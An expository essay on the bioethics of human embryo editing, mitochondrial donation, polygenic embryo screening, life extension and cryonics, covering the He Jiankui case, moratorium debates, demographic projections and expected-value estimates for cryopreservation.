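In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues described CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. When the cell repairs the cut, it can introduce a change. Żuradzki and colleagues recount that by 2014 scientists had used the tool to make heritable changes in monkeys. According to Fisher, scientists and bioethicists met in Napa, California, in January 2015 to discuss what the tool might mean for people.

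Two opposed statements appeared that March. In *Nature*, Edward Lanphier and four colleagues asked scientists to stop editing human reproductive cells, even in laboratory research. They feared that a public outcry would damage work on treating patients. Lanphier had an interest in such treatments because he ran a company developing them and chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group. A week later in *Science*, David Baltimore, Doudna and other participants in the Napa meeting opposed any attempt to make a gene-edited baby but wanted laboratory research to continue. Research continued, and in April a Chinese team published the first gene-editing experiment on human embryos.

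The American, British and Chinese science academies held an international summit in Washington in December 2015. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies was more permissive. It said trials might one day go ahead to prevent serious disease if parents had no reasonable alternative, doctors changed the gene only to a version that many healthy people already carry, and there was strict oversight and long-term follow-up. The committee did not require broad consensus, though it wanted public discussion to continue. Its report left room for such trials under these conditions, although Fisher describes it as calling for a moratorium.

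### He Jiankui

In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene *CCR5*, which most strains of HIV need to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics can prevent infection at conception by washing the sperm. The edit was meant to protect the girls from infection later in life, which people can avoid in other ways. Some critics therefore called it enhancement, according to *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (Mullin, 2025). He Jiankui's own data suggested that neither girl had the natural protective variant and that one still had a working copy of the gene.

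In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and found that he had forged ethics documents. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, he was also fined three million yuan, about $430,000, and the case revealed a third edited child.

He Jiankui's experiment clearly broke the 2017 conditions, but nobody had the job of enforcing them. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited what he did but carried no serious penalty. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some privately told him to stop, but none spoke out publicly, and there was no international body to report him to. The conditions also left him room to defend the experiment. He presented HIV as a serious disease that needed a new solution, and he published his own list of ethical principles in a journal the week the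 experiment became public. He seems to have expected admiration, since his application for ethics approval compared the project to IVF, which had won a Nobel Prize.

The norms had more effect afterwards. Nearly all prominent scientists in the field condemned He, and China made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. In March 2019, Charpentier and 17 others called in *Nature* for a moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each country would decide openly for itself. Others, including Doudna, preferred strict conditions without a moratorium. In 2020 an international commission said that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make the intended change and no others, and that the first uses should be limited to a few couples with serious single-gene diseases. The World Health Organization recommended a way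 for people to report illicit experiments. At a third summit in 2023, the organisers still considered the technique too unsafe to use.

No other edited babies are known. The bans, the condemnation and the poor reliability of the editing may partly explain this. Nobody has published an independent examination of the children, so what is known about them provides little evidence about whether the editing was safe. The bioengineer Krishanu Saha told Scientific American that some people nevertheless took the lack of reported problems as a sign of safety.

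### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Britain permitted a different heritable change only after years of review. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Mutations in it can damage the heart, muscles and brain. In pronuclear transfer, doctors fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the parents' nuclear DNA. The child gets nearly all its mitochondria from the donor, and a girl can pass them to her own children.

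Craven, Herbert and colleagues (2015), in *Research into Policy*, describe the 17 years that led to the law. A 1998 report recommended allowing embryo research on mitochondrial disease, and the team at Newcastle University got a licence for such research in 2005. In 2008 Parliament passed an act that allowed later regulations to permit the treatment. An expert panel then reviewed safety three times, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics supported the treatment in 2012, and the fertility regulator, the HFEA, consulted the public. In February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48. The council's *UK approves regulation on mitochondrial DNA donation* (2015) notes that speakers cited its review several times in both debates, which is better evidence of influence than exists for most bioethics reports.

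Craven and colleagues were answering critics who thought the law was rushed, and they belonged to the team that wanted to offer the treatment. Haimes and Taylor, in *Sharpening the cutting edge*, object even to the term "mitochondrial donation" because it understates the egg provider's contribution. She gives a whole egg, and doctors transfer the parents' DNA into it.

The Newcastle clinic received its licence in 2017, but the regulator still had to approve each patient. By July 2025 the regulator had approved 35 (HFEA, 2025). That month the clinic published its first results. Of 22 women who had the procedure, eight became pregnant, and seven had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins. Newcastle Hospitals reports a similar pregnancy rate, 16 of 39, among women who had ordinary embryo testing instead.

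All eight babies were healthy at birth. Five had no detectable trace of the mother's mutation. In the other three, mutated DNA made up between 5% and 20% of the mitochondrial DNA in blood and urine, well below the 80% at which these mutations usually cause disease. One child developed an abnormal heart rhythm, which responded to treatment. Another had a condition that *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) calls infant myoclonic epilepsy and the hospital's announcement calls "brief startles". It went away without treatment. The doctors doubt that the mutations caused either problem, but eight children are far too few to rule out a harm that affects, say, one in ten, because there would be a 43% chance of seeing no cases among them.

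The clinic was also slow to report. Center for Genetics and Society's *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* points out that a newspaper revealed in 2023 that babies had been born, two years before the full results came out. The doctors plan to offer check-ups until the children are five. That may not be long enough, because mice with two kinds of mitochondrial DNA can seem healthy at birth but develop heart and muscle problems as adults.

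*线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of an investigation by *Nature*, describes the mouse experiments. The investigation found clinics in several countries selling the technique to women who have no mitochondrial disease, on the theory that young mitochondria improve old eggs. One clinic in Kyiv charges from $7,400. In a 2019 study, one of 30 participants had a baby, and in a 2023 study six of 25 did. Neither had a control group. Mary Herbert, who led the work on pregnancies at Newcastle, called selling the treatment on such evidence fundamentally wrong. Britain's careful process protected patients in Britain, but it may also have made the technique look more respectable in other countries.

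### What embryo screening can deliver

The commercial version of a "designer baby" relies on scoring IVF embryos rather than editing them. Companies add up the small effects of thousands of DNA variants on a trait to get a polygenic score for each embryo. Nucleus Genomics, for example, predicts embryos' risks of heart disease and diabetes, according to Zimmer (2026). Some companies also predict intelligence.

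Parents can estimate the likely gain with a short formula. Let *s* be the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ. Let *R* be the share of the variation between people that the score predicts, and *m* the number of standard deviations by which the best of several random draws usually beats the average. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

*m* × *s* × √(*R*/2).

The formula halves *R* because embryos from the same couple vary only about half as much genetically as unrelated people do. For five embryos, *m* is 1.16. If the score predicts 5% of the variation, the gain is 1.16 × 15 × 0.158, or 2.8 points.

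| Embryos to choose from | Score predicts 5% | Score predicts 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 6.3 points |
| 5, if each transfer has a 50% chance of failing | 1.6 points | 2.7 points |

Few couples have ten healthy embryos, and the first transfer often fails, so the bottom row is the most realistic. Even its figures may be too high, because scores predict partly by picking up differences between families' homes, and siblings share a home. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing among ten embryos with the scores then available would gain about 2.5 points. Some companies now advertise scores at least as good as those in the right-hand column. Siblings differ by about 12 points on average, so the chosen child could easily turn out less clever than a child from another of the embryos would have been.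 Even if Habermas is right that design threatens a child's freedom, choosing an embryo for an expected gain of two or three points is a very weak form of design.

Screening embryos for disease can sound more effective than it is. If choosing the lowest-risk embryo cuts the risk of a disease by 40%, but only 1% of people get it, the risk falls from 1% to 0.6%. About 250 couples would have to choose embryos this way to prevent one case.

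### Start-ups and a ten-year moratorium

In the summer of 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about plans for gene-edited babies. Her company, later called Manhattan Genomics, was the first to announce such plans publicly. It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. According to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026), Origin Genomics aims to show that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks. Undark also describes the start-ups Preventive, which talks about preventing disease, and Bootstrap Bio, which asks on its website why "only the smart" should have access to smart genes.

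The medical market for editing embryos is tiny, because most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disease can already use IVF to find an unaffected embryo. Editing would offer something new mainly to couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders that put American births to such couples at fewer than a dozen a year. Max Berry, the co-founder of another biotech company, drew the commercial conclusion at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, with a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". One of the meeting's organisers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, hopes that a more intelligent generation could help humanity survive artificial intelligence.

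The technique has improved since He's experiment. In 2026 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University reported changing two sites in human embryos with base editing, which swaps single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. The embryos had no large deletions. But they survived only when the researchers delivered the editor as a protein, and most were mosaics, meaning their cells did not all carry the same DNA. A clinic that tests a few cells from a mosaic embryo cannot know what DNA the others carry. The study's first author, Štěpán Jeřábek, says in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that many safety questions need answers before clinics could use the method. Nucleus Genomics, which now sells embryo selection, will help pay for the next stage of the research.

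In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two professional societies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They argued that it met no compelling medical need, that its safety problems were unsolved and that there was no ethical agreement about it (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They also wanted journals and funders to deny rewards to anyone who went ahead, and suppliers to withhold equipment. These measures were a sensible response to He, who had wanted recognition and had worked with ordinary laboratory supplies. The groups have the same interest as Lanphier had ten years earlier, since many of their members develop gene therapies for patients and would suffer from a scandal. Smith and Hunt repeated the call in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*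 (2026).

BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force, but two less publicised rules do. For about a decade, Congress has attached a provision of roughly 100 words to its spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing, forbids its licensees to use it for heritable changes. Both rules have gaps. Congress must renew its rule every year, and founders have talked about working in Honduras or the United Arab Emirates.

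In April 2026 the Hastings Center invited Tie to debate embryo editing with the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* asked whether the invitation made her venture look respectable. Tie had boasted that early-stage start-ups do not usually get such invitations. Nordmann had complained that ethicists make imaginary technologies look real by discussing them, and in this case the discussion also gave Tie something to tell investors.

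### How the forecasts have done

Many writers about "designer babies" imagined parents ordering traits from a list. So far, parents can only choose among the few embryos they have, which changes the odds of a trait slightly. Savulescu's 2001 paper had the method right, because it was about selection. Intelligence is a poor target for gene editing because it depends on thousands of variants, and editing changes only one or two sites at a time.

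Forecasts of timing were wrong in both directions. Edited children arrived in 2018, earlier than most experts thought responsible or likely, but useful genetic enhancement has still not arrived. Current estimates for embryo editing also vary widely. Berry said a well-funded group could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. In June 2025 Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, thought the technique was three to five years from clinical use. The three organisations behind the moratorium expect the necessary research to take much more than a decade. Their estimate and Berry's could both be right, because Berry was estimating how soon someone could implant edited embryos, while the organisations were estimating how long it would take to understand the risks.

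Demand is hard to judge from opinion polls. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Behaviour is a better guide, and it suggests that some people will buy embryo scores. But only 2.6% of American births in 2023 involved IVF, and few fertile couples will go through hormone injections and egg collection to gain two IQ points. Cheap eggs made from skin cells would change that, since a couple could then choose from hundreds of embryos.

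The boldest forecast about inequality came from the biologist Lee Silver, who imagined in *Remaking Eden* (1997) that the descendants of rich, genetically enriched families would eventually become a separate species. Nothing so far supports this. Even if rich families gained three IQ points per generation and married only one another, they would need five generations to move ahead by one standard deviation, which would give other people over a century to get the same technology. Access is already unequal, because IVF is expensive and many people cannot get even proven tests for serious disease. The 2020 commission thought there might be thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa whose embryos would all inherit sickle cell disease. These couples are the largest group with a medical reason to want editing, but the start-ups are in the United States.

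## Life extension and cryonics

Life extension and cryonics, unlike choosing or editing embryos, are meant to give more years to people who are already alive. Life extension would slow their ageing, and cryonics freezes them after death in case doctors can someday repair them. Only cryonics is already in use, but bioethicists wrote very little about it, while a presidential council gave life extension a long chapter in 2003.

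### Whether death is good for us

In *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, a 2001 essay in First Things, Leon Kass said he thought that much longer lives would not be good for the people who lived them. He set aside the common worries about crowding and about the rich outliving everyone else. He doubted that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games. He also thought that a deadline makes people take life seriously, that we may love things partly because they do not last, and that only someone who can die can give her life for something noble.

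Kass admitted that learning and the best friendships might keep growing for as long as people lived, but he considered these rare exceptions. His arguments work better against immortality than against another twenty or fifty years of life. Slower ageing would not prevent wars or car crashes, so people could still be brave. A firefighter with a century ahead of her would risk more than a firefighter does today. People who grew bored with one pursuit, such as tennis, could take up another.

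Kass argued that nobody can name a reasonable number of extra years, so a wish for ten more is really a wish never to die. But nobody can name such a number for existing medicine either. A cardiologist cannot say at what age her patients should stop wanting to live, yet few people conclude that she is pursuing immortality.

The philosopher Bernard Williams had made a more careful argument in 1973. He discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who has been 42 for three centuries and has become bored and cold. Williams thought that desires, such as wanting to finish a book or raise a child, give us reason to go on living. He argued that if Elina's character stays the same, she will eventually run out of such desires. If it keeps changing, the person alive in a thousand years may have so little in common with her that she has no reason to care about that person's survival.

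John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in 1994 that some pleasures, such as music and good food, can be repeated indefinitely with enough time between them. People also change a great deal between the ages of 10 and 70 without regarding this as a kind of death. In any case, Williams's argument gives no reason to die at 80. He thought death was bad for anyone with desires that give them a reason to go on living, and many people of 80 have such desires.

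In *Setting Limits* (1987), Daniel Callahan argued that medicine should help people live out a natural lifespan, into their late seventies or early eighties, and that after this public money should go toward relieving suffering rather than prolonging life. When others proposed extending the lifespan itself, he said he could think of no existing social problem that this would solve.

### "Ageless bodies"

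The President's Council on Bioethics, by then chaired by Kass, devoted a chapter of *Beyond Therapy* (2003) to "ageless bodies". The council assumed that someone would find a way to slow ageing and that most people would use it, and it considered three ways this might change a life. Every stage from childhood to decline might lengthen, the healthy middle years might last longer, or people might stay well until a sudden decline at the end.

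The council expected some benefits, including more time to start a second career or complete a project. But it worried that people would feel less urgency, put off having children and fear death more. It also predicted a "glut of the able", in which people who stayed vigorous for many more decades would have little reason to retire. Younger people would then wait longer for responsibility, and institutions would be slower to adopt new ideas. Widespread life extension might therefore leave everyone worse off, even if any one person would gain from living longer.

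The members knew that someone could have raised similar worries in 1900, when American life expectancy was 48. By 1999 it was about 78, and hardly anyone wanted to go back. They answered that the increase had come from preventing early deaths, whereas slowing ageing would raise the maximum lifespan, which had changed little. This difference is important in biology but matters less for the harms they feared. A chief executive who stays until 85 blocks a younger colleague's promotion whether or not anyone lives to 130. The council also admitted that nobody had properly studied the social harms of the earlier increase, which would have been the best available evidence.

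The council's worry that longer lives would lead to fewer births has partly come true, but for other reasons. American fertility fell from about 2.0 children per woman in 2003 to 1.6 in 2023, while life expectancy rose by only about a year. The council had said that contraception and income also affect births, and some members doubted that awareness of death had much effect on birth rates. The chapter made no recommendations, so none can be checked against later policy.

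### The replies

The British philosopher John Harris thought the objectors had failed to notice that doctors who save a life only postpone a death. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025), he concluded that if we have a duty to save lives, we have an equal duty to extend them indefinitely. He thought it might be better to limit births if the world became too crowded.

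Harris's argument makes it hard to approve of heart surgery while objecting in principle to a drug that slows ageing. It is less convincing about how strong the duty is, since many people think a dying 20-year-old has a stronger claim to help than someone who has already lived 150 years. The 2025 article describes an unpublished survey of 198 members of the British public that suggests something similar. Asked to choose between possible worlds, 69% preferred 2 million people living to 100 over 64 million living to 75. But respondents' preference for longer lives over more lives began to reverse once lifespans reached 150.

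*Tragedy and delight* (2011) describes a dilemma in which treatments may not be able to improve people's health without also lengthening their lives. Slowing ageing would make age-related disease less common at any given age, perhaps relieving as much suffering as antibiotics did, but it would also extend the lifespan. Someone who objects to longer lives would therefore have to let many people get dementia and cancer earlier than necessary.

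The philosopher Christine Overall connected the debate to inequality in *Aging, Death, and Human Longevity* (2003). She argued that people who call 80 years enough tend to imagine someone who has had a good education, interesting work and some leisure. A woman who has spent her life in poverty, caring for other people, may have had little chance to do what she wanted. According to Overall, such people have a particular claim to more good years. Her argument supports giving them priority for life extension, though they would probably be the last to get an expensive new treatment.

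The biologist David Sinclair told Kass in a radio debate that medicine could add only a modest amount, perhaps 30%, to the human lifespan. Kass replied that a modest success often leads to much larger ones. In *Escape Velocity*, Aubrey de Grey (2004), a British researcher and campaigner against ageing, agreed with Kass on this point. He expected the first treatments to give people about 30 more healthy years, during which scientists would develop better ones. He argued that as long as medicine added more than a year of life expectancy each year, people would never need to die of old age.

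De Grey thought such people might live for 1,000 years on average. That is about how long people would live if everyone kept a young adult's risk of dying, roughly 1 in 1,000 a year. The urgency of both Kass's warning and de Grey's research depended on a forecast like this, so neither man had much reason to question it.

### Whether the world would fill up

The demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova have tested the overpopulation forecast in the most detail. In 2010 they projected Sweden's 2005 population of about 9.1 million a century ahead under different assumptions about ageing. They kept fertility at its 2005 level of slightly under two children per woman. In their main scenario, a person's risk of dying stopped rising at 60.

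If the yearly risk of death stays at *h*, half the people alive now will die within about 0.69/*h* years. For Swedish men of 60, *h* was a little over 0.9%, so at that constant risk half of them would live at least another 74 years. Max More, a philosopher who used to run the cryonics organisation Alcor, summarises the results in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*.

| Scenario for Sweden | Change in population over 100 years |
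|---|---|
| No change in ageing | Falls by about a third |
| 10% of people stop ageing at 60 | Falls by 28% |
| 10% stop ageing at first, and nearly everyone does eventually | Falls by about 13% |
| Everyone stops ageing at 60 | Rises by 22% |
| Everyone's risk of death starts falling at 40, towards that of a 10-year-old | Rises by 47% |

According to More, these figures mean that longer lives would have little effect on population. But it is fairer to compare them with the population if people kept ageing. If everyone stopped ageing at 60, Sweden would have about 11 million people instead of 6 million, or roughly 80% more. Many people might welcome that in a country that would otherwise shrink by a third.

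The hundred-year limit also matters. Gavrilov and Gavrilova explain in *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* (2018) that if women have fewer than two children on average, the population approaches an upper limit. Suppose that three generations of equal size are alive, each later generation is 85% as large as the one before, and nobody ever dies. The later generations add 0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³ + …, or about 5.7 times the size of one original generation. Together with the original three, that makes about 8.7, so the population would level off at almost three times its starting size, but this would take centuries.

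More also quotes the demographer S. Jay Olshansky, who told Kass's council in 2002 that if Americans became immortal, their population would grow more slowly than it did during the baby boom. Olshansky assumed about 15 births a year for every 1,000 people. At that rate, the population would still more than quadruple in a century. The Swedish model gives a much lower figure mainly because women in it stop having children at the usual age, so the birth rate keeps falling as 150-year-olds accumulate.

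That assumption might not hold if medicine also kept women fertile for longer. Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues (2015) used a global model in *Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence* and found that populations would surge. According to Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence*, the model assumed an end to age-related infertility. They also found that a larger, healthier workforce would increase economic growth, but that governments would have to abolish retirement almost completely and poorer countries might be unable to afford the treatments. Gavrilov and Gavrilova have not made a world projection and say the answer would depend on future fertility.

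The overpopulation forecast is therefore weak for countries with low fertility and unresolved for the rest. Many demographers now worry about population decline instead. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* (2025) compares lower mortality with higher fertility as ways to limit that decline by 2050. Bulgaria had 6.9 million people in 2021, and the United Nations expects it to have 5.45 million in 2050. It would have 6.29 million with Japan's death rates, but 5.88 million if its women immediately began having enough children to replace their generation. In at least 28 countries and territories, longer lives would help more than higher fertility. Population decline is therefore one example for Callahan of a social problem that longer lives might ease, provided people also worked longer.

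Bioethicists still discuss the older worry that life extension would cause overpopulation. In 2025 *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* argued that the longest-lived societies have very low birth rates, and that birth rates also fell when fewer children died of malaria. The same year *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* suggested that people might forgo life extension out of love, partly to avoid the risk of governments restricting births.

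### Forecasts and death rates

Olshansky told TIME (2024) that he had predicted in 1990 that life expectancy would rise more slowly in the early twenty-first century. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), he and his colleagues tested this prediction using deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and in Hong Kong and the United States. They found that improvement in life expectancy had slowed. Average life expectancy had risen but the maximum lifespan had not, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). The researchers thought that at most 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100, as sportärztezeitung reported in *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*.

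Advocates answer that these figures describe medicine that treats one disease at a time. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that treatments aimed at ageing itself are a new approach and should achieve more. Olshansky and his colleagues allow for this possibility, calling radical extension implausible unless scientists can slow ageing considerably. Their data show that ordinary medical progress will not produce very long lives, but cannot show whether a new kind of treatment will work.

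Curing every cancer would add only about 3.5 years to American life expectancy, because people saved from cancer soon die of something else. Slowing ageing would in theory delay all the common causes of death together, but trials have been small or have not begun. By 2025 American researchers had spent about ten years trying to raise money for TAME, a trial that would give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, to about 3,000 older people to see whether it delays several diseases at once.

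In PEARL, a trial that reported in 2025, 114 healthy adults took either low weekly doses of rapamycin or a placebo for about a year. Rapamycin extends the lives of mice, but in PEARL it did not significantly reduce fat around the organs, the trial's main measure. Women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration allowed the company Life Biosciences to try partial reprogramming in people with damaged optic nerves. The method uses genes that can make old cells behave more like young ones.

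None of these trials could show that people live longer, since that might take longer than the researchers' lifetimes. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, a review from September 2026, blames part of the slow progress on an irrational fear of the subject. It points out that if the fear of a longer old age counted against anti-aging research, it would also count against research on heart attacks.

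Forecasts with dates have done badly so far. In 2001 Kass predicted that many more people would "almost certainly" inject growth hormone against ageing after a patent expired in 2002. A 2007 review of trials in healthy older people found small changes in muscle and fat and frequent side effects. American law forbids selling the hormone for this purpose. In 2004 de Grey said the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. That person would now be 82, so the first treatments would have to arrive fairly soon for the forecast to come true.

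### The gaps that already exist

*The Vain Quest for Human Immortality*, published in First Things in 2011, called research on radical life extension a luxury that most of the world could not afford. There was already much to do about existing differences in lifespan. In 2016 Raj Chetty and colleagues reported that the richest 1% of American men lived 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1%, a gap about four times what a cure for cancer would add to life expectancy.

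The President's Council mentioned such inequality mainly in its notes. In one, it said that simple measures against early death could still do a great deal in poorer countries. In another, it accepted that longevity treatments might reach only the wealthy at first, though its main discussion assumed that nearly everyone would use them. The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *Beyond Therapy* says the council worked on the report for about sixteen months. The council could have spent some of that time on why poor Americans die early, so in this case the debate probably did displace other work, though only one chapter was about ageing.

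It is harder to argue that the quest for immortality took money from the poor. According to the 2026 review of anti-ageing drugs, more than 99% of the research support from the US National Institutes of Health goes to work on individual diseases. Kuruc and Manley write that ageing causes most deaths even in the least developed regions, and they consider it a neglected problem for poor and rich alike. They are right about the deaths, but a vaccine that a child needs this year has a stronger claim to funding than a treatment that does not yet exist.

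### What happens to the body

Cryonics organisations begin the procedure once a doctor has declared the patient legally dead. Ideally, a team is already waiting at the bedside. The team restarts circulation with a chest-compression machine, cools the body in ice water and gives drugs to prevent clots. Surgeons then replace much of the blood with chemicals similar to antifreeze, which prevent ice crystals from tearing the tissue and, in high enough concentrations, allow it to turn into a glass-like solid, a process called vitrification. The organisation stores the body in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, a temperature at which almost no chemical reactions take place. Some patients choose to have only their heads stored.

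Future doctors would have to rewarm the body without letting ice form, remove the toxic chemicals, repair cracks and the damage done when the heart stopped, and cure whatever killed the patient. Someone who had stored only a head would also need a body, and R3 Bio's founder reportedly saw this as one use for brainless clones. Supporters generally expect the repairs to require molecule-sized machines. Others hope to scan the brain and run it on a computer, though it is debatable whether the result would be the same person or a copy.

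In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota vitrified rat kidneys, stored them for up to 100 days, rewarmed them using magnetic particles and transplanted them into five rats. The kidneys kept all five alive. In 2025 Alexander German and colleagues reported that slices of mouse brain recovered electrical activity after vitrification. A human brain is far larger, which makes it harder to cool and warm evenly, and a cryonics patient's brain has usually gone without oxygen for some time.

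### What bioethicists said about it

David Shaw had few earlier papers to respond to when he published an article on what he called cryoethics in 2009. He considered the objections that cryonics is unnatural, that a revived patient would have no friends or family, and that patients might live less fully to save for it. He concluded in favour of cryonics with a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God because there is little to lose and everything to gain. Shaw reasoned that if cryonics fails, the patient would have been dead without it anyway.

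The usual objections to Pascal's wager apply less strongly here, since Shaw's argument does not depend on an infinite reward. But the patient can lose more than Shaw allowed. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges at least $28,000, and Alcor in Arizona charges more than $200,000 for a whole body. Many members pay through life insurance, so some of the cost falls on people who would otherwise have inherited the money.

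In 2015 Ole Martin Moen made a more scientific case, arguing that cryonics has a small but real chance of success and that a small chance is better than certain death. He had a point about the definition of death, which doctors have changed before. They once regarded a stopped heart as final and now often restart it. But doctors have already revived patients whose hearts had stopped, whereas nobody has revived a cryonics patient.

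Francesca Minerva's *The Ethics of Cryonics* (2018) is a rare book-length treatment of the subject. One can answer the complaint that the money would do more good elsewhere by pointing out that we do not usually condemn people for buying an expensive car. This supports a person's right to buy cryonics, but it does not show that the purchase is a good use of the money.

In an earlier paper, Minerva and Anders Sandberg proposed letting terminally ill patients begin cryopreservation before they die, so that their brains suffer less damage. They argued that this differs from euthanasia because its aim is to prolong life. But if revival proves impossible, the doctor has still killed the patient. In 1992 a California court refused this option to Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with a brain tumour. He lived until 2006, and might have lost many of those years if he had won and acted quickly.

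Critics also worry about false hope and about harm to surviving relatives, which can occur whether or not revival is possible. Of 17 people known to have been frozen by 1973, only the first remains preserved. Several of the others thawed in a cemetery vault in Chatsworth, California, after the man in charge ran short of money, and relatives later won a lawsuit against him. In 2010 an Iowa court ordered the brother and sister of Orville Richardson, who had paid Alcor to preserve his head, to let the company exhume him more than a year after they had buried him.

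### The girl in the High Court

In October 2016 a 14-year-old girl with terminal cancer asked the High Court in London to help her. She had read about cryonics and wanted "a chance to be cured and woken up". Her mother supported her, and her mother's parents had raised the money, about £37,000. Her father, who had not seen her for years, opposed the plan. He feared that even if it worked, she might wake in 200 years without any relatives and might not remember things. He later said he would respect her wishes, but only if he could see her body after she died.

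The girl was too young to make a will, and in English law her parents had equal claims to decide what happened to her body. Mr Justice Peter Jackson gave her mother the sole right to decide and forbade her father to interfere. He said he was settling a dispute between parents, not ruling on whether cryonics was a good idea. He visited her in hospital, and she died on 17 October knowing that he had granted her request.

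The hospital later told the judge that the volunteers who prepared the girl's body were disorganised and poorly equipped, and that on her last day her mother had been preoccupied with the arrangements and less available to her. People could have documented and reduced these present harms without taking any view about the future. The judge suggested that ministers consider regulating cryonics, which the law on human tissue had not anticipated. He could hardly have delayed his own decision until the science was settled, because a refusal would have taken away the girl's only chance, however small, and her knowledge that she had one.

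### How much a small chance is worth

In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists about how the brain stores long-term memories. Seventy per cent agreed that the brain stores them mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between cells, which preservation might keep. The median estimate was about a 40% chance that someone could in principle extract memories from a static snapshot of a brain's structure, and about the same chance of creating a working computer emulation from a preserved brain. The median date for the first human emulation was around 2125. Opinions varied widely. One of the survey's researchers runs a cryonics company, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

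The 40% does not mean that a cryonics patient has a 40% chance of waking up. It covers one step and assumes that the preservation went well. At least four other things must happen: a team must reach the patient in time and do its work properly, someone must keep the body cold for as long as necessary, scientists must learn how to revive it, and people must then choose to revive the patient into a life worth living. If each of these has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of success is

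0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%.

If revival would give the patient 50 good years, the procedure is worth 1.25 years on average, and at $28,000 it costs about $22,400 for each expected year. The table shows how the result changes if the four other steps are more or less likely.

| Chance of each of the four other steps | Chance of revival | Expected years gained | Cost per expected year |
|---|---|---|---|
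| 30% | 0.3% | 0.16 | about $173,000 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 1.25 | about $22,400 |
| 70% | 9.6% | 4.8 | about $5,800 |

Small differences multiply, as they do in forecasts of harm, so revival is about 30 times as likely in the bottom row as in the top one. If revival takes a century, the chance that something goes wrong must stay below about 0.7% a year for the body to have an even chance of staying cold. The cheapest price also usually excludes a team at the bedside, which reduces the patient's chance of good preservation.

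With the middle figures, cryonics costs no more per expected year than some treatments that rich countries pay for. But the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its best charities can save a life, usually a young child's, for roughly $5,000, or about $100 per year of life gained. Cryonics looks reasonable compared with other things people buy for themselves, but very poor compared with giving. Assuming 1,000 extra years of life instead of 50 would improve every row twentyfold, even with no new evidence about freezing brains.

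### Why ageing got a council and cryonics a few papers

Respectable scientists supported life extension. Researchers had already made worms, flies and mice live longer, and one member of Kass's council, Elizabeth Blackburn, studied the chromosome tips that shorten as cells divide. Cryonics had hardly any such support, and a bioethicist who took it seriously risked looking gullible. In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology, whose members study living things at low temperatures, changed its rules so that it could expel anyone who froze the dead in the hope of reviving them.

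The two also differed in scale. A drug that slowed ageing might affect almost everyone, while cryonics organisations have frozen only several hundred people. If both worked, that difference alone would justify giving more time to ageing. It does not justify ignoring cryonics, because an hour spent on a small practice with identifiable victims may do more good than another hour spent on a drug that nobody has.

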